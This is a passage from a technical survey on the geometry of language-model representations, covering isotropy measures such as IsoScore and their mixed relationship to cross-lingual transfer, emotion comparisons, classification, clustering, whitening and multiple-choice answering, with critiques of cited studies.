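In their comparison of 21 models, Holmström and colleagues tested the neighbour-based measure that predicted transfer between languages so well, along with three other measures of how far languages share representations. To compute one of these three, $\lambda$, they kept just enough principal directions to cover 98% of the variance, fitted a cluster to each language's tokens, and counted the tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own. A high count is supposed to mean that the languages share a representation.

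In every model with a high $\lambda$, two directions out of 1,024 or more covered 98% of the variance. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of ten languages a token came from. In the layers with a high $\lambda$, classifiers did no better than guessing when given only the two dominant directions, but were right 96% to 99% of the time when given all the others. The languages looked mixed because the measure left out nearly all the information that distinguishes them.

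The measure also fails for XGLM-4.5B, whose variance is spread over many directions. Its $\lambda$ is 0.03, the same as that of the mostly English OPT-6.7B, although XGLM transfers much better. Across all the models, $\lambda$ had a rank correlation of only 0.52 with transfer. The neighbour-based measure predicted transfer much better, and subtracting the mean changed it by only 0.003 on average.

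Another measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the pattern of similarities among the same sentences in two languages. Its correlation with transfer was only 0.14. Holmström and colleagues suggest that the shared direction of the vectors inflates it, but the measure subtracts the mean. A more likely cause is the concentration of variance in a few directions, because those directions count much more in the calculation than the rest. Anisotropy doesn't seem to harm transfer itself, since Qwen3 and SmolLM3 transfer best despite being extremely anisotropic.

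Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, met a similar problem when comparing how twelve models represent emotions. For each of 21 emotions, Jeong averaged a model's representations of short passages about that emotion, then subtracted the mean over all the emotions. The 210 pairwise cosines between the resulting vectors show, for example, whether "anxious" is closer to "afraid" than to "calm". Two models organise emotions similarly if their sets of cosines have a high rank correlation.

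Among five families of models, the correlations between the instruction-tuned versions were 0.74 to 0.92. The exception was the base version of Gemma-3 1B, whose correlations with the other eleven models, including its own instruction-tuned version, were only 0.17 to 0.25. It also had the highest average cosine between unrelated sentences, 0.997. Jeong concludes that the low correlations are not reliable evidence of how Gemma represents emotions, and recommends distrusting comparisons when a model's average cosine is above 0.95.

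The warning is sensible, but 0.95 is not a sharp limit. Gemma's instruction-tuned version has an average cosine of 0.982, and its correlations with the five other families were still 0.53 to 0.63. Rescaling the table doesn't help because, as Jeong points out, subtracting a constant from every cosine and dividing by another positive constant leaves their order, and therefore the correlation, unchanged.

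A high average cosine can't be the direct cause of the failure, because Jeong subtracted the mean before comparing the emotions. Jeong suggests that noise dominates Gemma's table, but independent noise in 1,152 dimensions would give cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The measured standard deviation is 0.33, which is typical of random vectors in about nine dimensions. A few dominant directions that have little to do with emotion would better explain this spread, as in the example where centring made the ranking worse.

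Part of the extreme anisotropy may also be an artefact of numerical precision. Jeong ran the models in a 16-bit format that can't represent numbers above 65,504, and Gemma's base version produced invalid values from about the twelfth layer onwards. The comparison used the ninth layer, which was still stable, but Jeong suggests repeating the measurement at higher precision. Removing the dominant directions before computing the cosines would be equally useful, because it could show whether the base model otherwise has an ordinary arrangement of emotions.

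## Clustering, classification and multiple-choice questions

Classification places fewer demands on the vectors than search, which requires every document to be at the right distance from the query. Texts with different labels have to lie apart, but the arrangement of texts within a label hardly matters. A model can achieve this by pulling each class together and pushing the classes apart. The vectors then vary a lot in a few directions and little in the rest, so isotropy could be a disadvantage on these tasks.

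### Two tight groups

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, try to prove that isotropy and clusters exclude each other. They measure clustering with the silhouette score described earlier. If $a(x)$ is a point's average distance to the others with its label, and $b(x)$ its average distance to the points of the nearest other label, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{b(x)-a(x)}{\max\{a(x),\,b(x)\}},$$

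so it rises when distances within a label shrink and distances between labels grow. Mickus and colleagues simplify this to maximising

$$O_S = \sum_{x,x'} \sigma(x,x')\,\|x-x'\|^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is −1 for two points with the same label and +1 otherwise. They reduce IsoScore to a similar sum in which every pair has a plus sign. Pairs with the same label therefore pull the two sums in opposite directions, and they conclude that a set of points "cannot both contain well-defined clusters and be isotropic".

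They extend the argument to linear classifiers, which score a label by the inner product of the text's vector $x$ and a vector $c$ for the label. The inner product equals $\frac12(\|x\|^2+\|c\|^2-\|x-c\|^2)$, so if the lengths are fixed, the score rises as $x$ moves towards $c$. In the extreme case, each class shrinks to a single point.

For example, suppose two groups are each a Gaussian cloud in ten dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction. If their centres are $2a$ apart, the combined variance is $1+a^2$ along the line between them and 1 in the other nine directions.

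| Distance between centres | Variance along the line | IsoScore | Silhouette score (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 101 | 0.02 | 0.8 |

Each group stays perfectly round throughout. The IsoScore falls only because the groups move apart.

Mickus and colleagues then tested the argument on real vectors. They trained a linear classifier for 1,000 updates and adjusted the text vectors directly during training, without further use of the model that had produced them. Two tasks used sentence vectors from SBERT, a model trained to represent whole sentences, and two used word2vec vectors. In all four, the silhouette score rose and the IsoScore fell. The last column gives the linear correlation between the two scores during training.

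| Task | Vectors | Items | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film reviews | SBERT | 10,662 | −0.81 |
| Does one sentence follow from another (SNLI) | SBERT | 9,842 | −0.88 |
| Parts of speech | word2vec | 11,462 | −0.95 |
| Broad categories of meaning (WordNet) | word2vec | 2,275 | −0.98 |

Across eight GLUE tasks, each with three sentence models, correlations ranged from −0.84 to −0.94. Rank correlations were stronger, at −0.97 or lower in every experiment.

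These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each one is calculated across successive points in the same training run. Any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions have a rank correlation near −1, whatever the reason. The directions were the same in all 28 combinations of task and model, which is better evidence.

Training could also move each sentence's vector freely, and the experiments included no test on new text. They therefore establish what a classification objective pulls vectors towards, but not whether a more isotropic model classifies unseen texts worse. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that enforced isotropy might help by keeping vectors from fitting one set of labels too closely. They also note that their argument does not cover deep classifiers with non-linear layers.

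### Three corners of a triangle

The general claim is too strong. A counterexample has three equally large classes in two dimensions, with all the points of each class at one corner of an equilateral triangle with corners at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The variance is 0.5 along both axes and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so the IsoScore is exactly 1. The silhouette score is also 1, because points with the same label coincide.

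The proof misses this case because it simplifies IsoScore. The score depends on the sum of the variances divided by the Euclidean norm of the vector of variances, and Mickus and colleagues say that they ignore the denominator. That leaves only the total variance, which measures how large a cloud of points is, but not how evenly it spreads across directions.

With more classes, the triangle becomes a simplex, a set of $K$ equally long vectors with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between any two (*Beyond Neural Collapse*, 2026). These vectors spread evenly over $K-1$ directions. If every class shrinks to a point, the IsoScore in $n$ dimensions is $(K-2)/(n-1)$. In 768 dimensions, the score is 0 for two classes, 0.01 for ten, 0.13 for a hundred and 1 for 769.

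Trained classifiers approach this arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho found in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) that the class means become equally long and separated by equal angles late in training. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists the conditions for a perfect simplex, which include equally large classes and at most one more class than there are dimensions. Next-token prediction violates the second condition because a vocabulary has far more tokens than a model has dimensions. According to *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026), a form of collapse still occurs in that case, but with different shapes.

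The conflict is therefore real for tasks with few labels, which include most classification benchmarks, but it concerns how evenly variance is spread across directions, not the average cosine. Two equal groups on opposite sides of the origin still have an average cosine near 0, so separating two classes can reduce a model's isotropy as measured by IsoScore while increasing it as measured by average cosine.

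### Invoices and whitened reviews

In one comparison, the model with the lower average cosine did better at classification. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan, 2026) compares SBERT with DeBERTa, a larger encoder, at sorting 2,168 real invoices into 12 accounting categories. For DeBERTa, it uses either the average of the token vectors or the vector of the special first token. The last two columns give accuracy after fine-tuning the last two or the last six layers.

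| Invoice vector | Average cosine before fine-tuning | Two layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.28 | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| DeBERTa, average | 0.93 | 93.0% | 36.6% |
| DeBERTa, first token | 0.99 | 90.1% | 35.2% |

Ceccherini and colleagues say that two model families are too few to establish an explanation. SBERT, unlike DeBERTa, was trained to represent whole texts. The researchers also suspect that DeBERTa has too many parameters for so few invoices.

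A comparison within SBERT is more informative. Adding labels such as "Vendor Name:" and "Price:" to every invoice raised the average cosine from 0.28 to 0.50, as expected when all texts gain the same words. After fine-tuning, SBERT performed about equally well with and without the labels.

Whitening changes the variance directly. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu whitened text vectors from eight models and trained linear classifiers on them. On one set of film reviews, whitening raised the IsoScore of LLaMA 2's vectors from almost 0 to almost 1. But average accuracy over seven data sets fell for every model, by 2.5 to 15.2 points.

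| Vectors | Dimensions | Average accuracy, raw | Average accuracy, whitened | Customer reviews, raw | Customer reviews, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 79.5 | 76.3 | 86.2 | 82.2 |
| OpenAI embedding model | 1,536 | 84.5 | 77.3 | 93.1 | 83.3 |
| LLaMA 2 | 4,096 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 89.2 | 61.3 |

Whitening may hurt classification because a classifier with limited training data can overfit the noise that whitening magnifies, which is a simpler explanation than isotropy itself being harmful. With enough texts, whitening is reversible, so a linear classifier with suitably adjusted weights can make exactly the same decisions as before. The losses grow with the number of dimensions, which fits this explanation.

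The customer reviews are an extreme case, because there are fewer reviews (3,777) than dimensions in LLaMA 2's vectors (4,096). If Forooghi and colleagues computed the covariance from these reviews alone, whitening would have put every pair of texts at the same distance (see the previous section). A classifier could then learn nothing from one review about another, and an accuracy of 61.3% with two labels is not far from guessing.

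### Grouping documents without labels

A clustering algorithm has no labels to learn from, so it can't compensate for awkward geometry as a trained classifier can. Ait-Saada and Nadif used clustering to test whether more isotropic vectors make better groups. They represented documents with BERT and RoBERTa, using either the last layer or the average of all layers, and compared the raw vectors with three reductions to ten dimensions:

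- PCA, which keeps the ten directions of greatest variance;
- whitened PCA, which also rescales these ten to equal variance;
- UMAP, which builds a network of nearest neighbours and arranges the points to preserve it.

The five document collections each contained 3 to 14 true groups, such as news topics. Ordinary k-means clusters by distance, and a spherical version clusters by cosine similarity.

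Whitened PCA produced by far the most isotropic vectors, and they clustered better than the raw vectors. UMAP vectors were usually less isotropic than the raw ones but clustered better than those from whitened PCA. In one example, the raw vectors had an isotropy of 0.5 and a clustering score of 0.2. One transformation raised isotropy to 0.88 and the score to 0.58, while another lowered isotropy to 0.13 and raised the score to 0.73. Averaging all layers also reduced isotropy and improved the clusters overall.

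The correlations between isotropy and clustering quality lay between −0.15 and 0.07 across all 80 combinations of model, layers, collection and transformation, and none was statistically significant. This held for three measures of isotropy, including one based on the average cosine, and for both versions of k-means.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that isotropy has no effect. The collections differ in difficulty, which adds variation to the scores unrelated to geometry. Whitening and UMAP also change much besides isotropy, and UMAP tends to tighten groups of neighbours. Still, the results rule out isotropy as a general guide to which vectors will cluster well.

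For ordinary k-means, part of this result was predictable, because a shared mean doesn't affect the distances between vectors. Spherical k-means is a better test because it depends on the origin, and Ait-Saada and Nadif found that it also worked on representations with low isotropy.

Whitening helped in these experiments but hurt the classifiers of Forooghi and colleagues, probably because the two methods keep different numbers of directions. Whitened PCA keeps only the ten strongest, so it discards the weak directions that full whitening magnifies.

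### One model with several prompts

Some recent embedding models take an instruction along with each text, for example to judge the sentiment of a review or find passages that answer a question. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, gave such models the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different instructions. Within each model, only the instruction varied, so any change in the geometry of the embeddings came from the instruction.

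They also tested how well the vectors perform when only their first few coordinates are kept. The table gives results for gte-Qwen2, whose vectors have 3,584 coordinates. The participation ratios follow from the IsoScores. For retrieval, the geometric measures describe the query vectors.

| Task | IsoScore | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension | Score, all coordinates | Score, 128 | Score, 8 |
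|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.005 | 20 | 22 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 85.7 |
| Clustering | 0.006 | 22 | 11 | 68.4 | 67.5 | 56.1 |
| Retrieval | 0.078 | 280 | 32 | 69.2 | 62.2 | 4.8 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.078 | 282 | 38 | 84.8 | 81.5 | 66.5 |

Classification prompts concentrate the variance in a few directions, while retrieval prompts spread it over many more. Eight coordinates are enough for nearly full accuracy in classification but are almost useless for retrieval. Random coordinates gave similar results to the first ones, so the model doesn't simply store the important information at the front. Two other models built on large language models had the same difference in IsoScore between classification and retrieval, but the difference was much smaller in nomic, a model with 137 million parameters.

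Tsukagoshi and Sasano suggest that recent models adapt their isotropy to the task. The prompts clearly change the geometry, but the experiment doesn't show that this change makes the model good at each task. Testing this would require mismatched prompts, for example using the classification vectors for search. The tasks also differ in how much information they need. Four of the five classification tasks have only two possible labels, for which one good direction is enough, while a search has to distinguish thousands of passages. The Wikipedia texts may also exaggerate the contrast, since encyclopaedia articles vary little in sentiment or toxicity.

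A comparison between two models is another reason not to expect isotropy to predict classification results. E5-large has an IsoScore of about 0.20, roughly forty times that of gte-Qwen2 with a classification prompt. But E5-large scores 75.7 on classification, below the 76.3 that gte-Qwen2 reaches with only two coordinates.

### The drop before an answer

A language model answers a multiple-choice question by choosing one letter, so researchers can follow a classification through its layers. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) measured the intrinsic dimension of the vectors at the last token of the question in 28 models. It typically rose, peaked in the middle layers and then fell. To see where the answer formed, they applied the unembedding matrix to each layer's vector and checked whether the right letter scored highest. On one set of knowledge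 questions, accuracy rose most sharply just after the peak in intrinsic dimension.

Joshi and colleagues also checked whether intrinsic dimension in the last layer predicts a model's performance. In the Llama family, lower values went with higher accuracy, but the strength of the relationship varied a lot between data sets. The relationship disappeared when they considered all the models that beat the baseline.

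*Isotropy Cliffs*, by Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, reports a much stronger relationship with IsoScore. They tested two Qwen models, two Llama models and Mistral-7B on four question sets: ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA, Head-QA and MMLU-Pro. Each question appeared in four formats, from ordinary prose to a layout full of separators, and with zero, two or four solved examples, for a total of 48 settings per model.

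IsoScore rose slowly from about 0.004 to about 0.012 and then dropped sharply between two neighbouring layers in the middle or later part of the model. At the same point, the vectors grouped by answer letter. In Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, the silhouette score rose from 0.02 to 0.27 across the drop, and the share of correct answers that could be read from the layer rose from 33% to 96%. This fits the two-group example, in which variance gathers in the few directions between the groups as they separate.

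For each setting, Coskun and colleagues computed the change in the logarithm of IsoScore between the two layers and correlated it with accuracy. A negative correlation means that accuracy tended to be higher where IsoScore dropped more. Over all settings and models, the correlation was −0.84, compared with only 0.03 for the change in intrinsic dimension. The table also gives each model's correlation over its 12 OpenBookQA settings, calculated from the published results.

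| Model | All 48 settings | OpenBookQA only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.78 | −0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.90 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.92 | −0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.82 | −0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.92 | −0.89 |

The second column matters because differences in difficulty between question sets are enough to produce a strong correlation. Models do well on ARC-Easy and usually have a large drop there, while they do badly on MMLU-Pro and have almost no drop. Within a single question set, a clear relationship remains in four models. It vanishes in Qwen3-8B, but that model's OpenBookQA accuracy varied only between 80% and 86%, which leaves little variation to predict.

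The MMLU-Pro results also suggest that a model can answer well without the drop in IsoScore. IsoScore fell in only 3 of the 60 settings and otherwise stayed level or rose. Yet Qwen3-8B answered about half of the questions correctly, compared with about 14% for guessing among seven options.

The size of the drop also does not reliably rank models by accuracy. On ARC-Easy in the compact format without examples, log IsoScore fell by 0.68 in Llama-3.2-3B, which had an accuracy of 79.8%, and by 0.29 in Qwen2.5-3B, which had an accuracy of 90.1%.

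Finding the drop also takes some manual judgement. Coskun and colleagues chose one pair of layers per model by inspecting several curves. One curve showed how often a question's five nearest neighbours had the same correct answer, so the choice relied partly on labels. They used the same pair for all 48 settings, which makes a lucky choice less likely, but anyone with a new model would have to inspect the curves again.

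The drop probably reflects a model's certainty about a letter more than whether the letter is correct. After the drop, the groups matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones in all five models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups in Qwen3-8B on OpenBookQA scored 0.94 against its own answers and 0.65 against the correct ones. A model that was confidently wrong should therefore also show a drop. Certainty and accuracy usually rise together on questions like these, which would explain the correlation.

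The measure also differs greatly from inter-type cosine similarity because it compares vectors from the same position in thousands of similar prompts, ignores their mean, and uses the change between two layers instead of the value at a single layer.

### Removing ten directions

Coskun and colleagues tested whether the drop in isotropy causes good answers by blocking it. They found the ten strongest directions in the model's representations of 4,000 OpenBookQA questions and removed them while the model answered 1,000 others. In a separate run, they strengthened these directions, which lowers isotropy. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

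| Model | Unchanged | Removed just before the drop | Removed just after it | Strengthened just after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.9 | 77.3 | 41.0 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6 | 85.2 | 82.4 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5 | 57.2 | 43.6 | 58.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6 | 69.4 | 45.4 | 70.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.4 | 62.3 | 35.4 | 68.6 |

Removing the directions after the drop more than doubled the mean IsoScore and lowered accuracy by 15 to 38 points in four of the models. Coskun and colleagues interpret this as causal evidence that the drop is important.

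The experiment shows that the ten directions matter at that layer, but it can't separate the effect of changing isotropy from the effect of removing the information they carry. After the drop, they hold 43% to 73% of the variance and much of the information that distinguishes one answer from another, so removing them would lower accuracy whatever happened to isotropy. Before the drop, the strongest directions contain little information about the answer, and removing them lowers accuracy much less.

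The last column supports this explanation. If low isotropy itself helped, strengthening the directions should have raised accuracy, because it lowered the mean IsoScore by 10% to 30%. But accuracy changed by less than a point in every model.

Like the others, Qwen3-8B lost its groups at the blocked layer, but the groups formed again about five layers later than usual, and its accuracy fell by only three points. A better test would shrink the ten directions to an ordinary size without deleting them and let the later layers adapt through further training. The vectors would then be more isotropic but still contain the answer.
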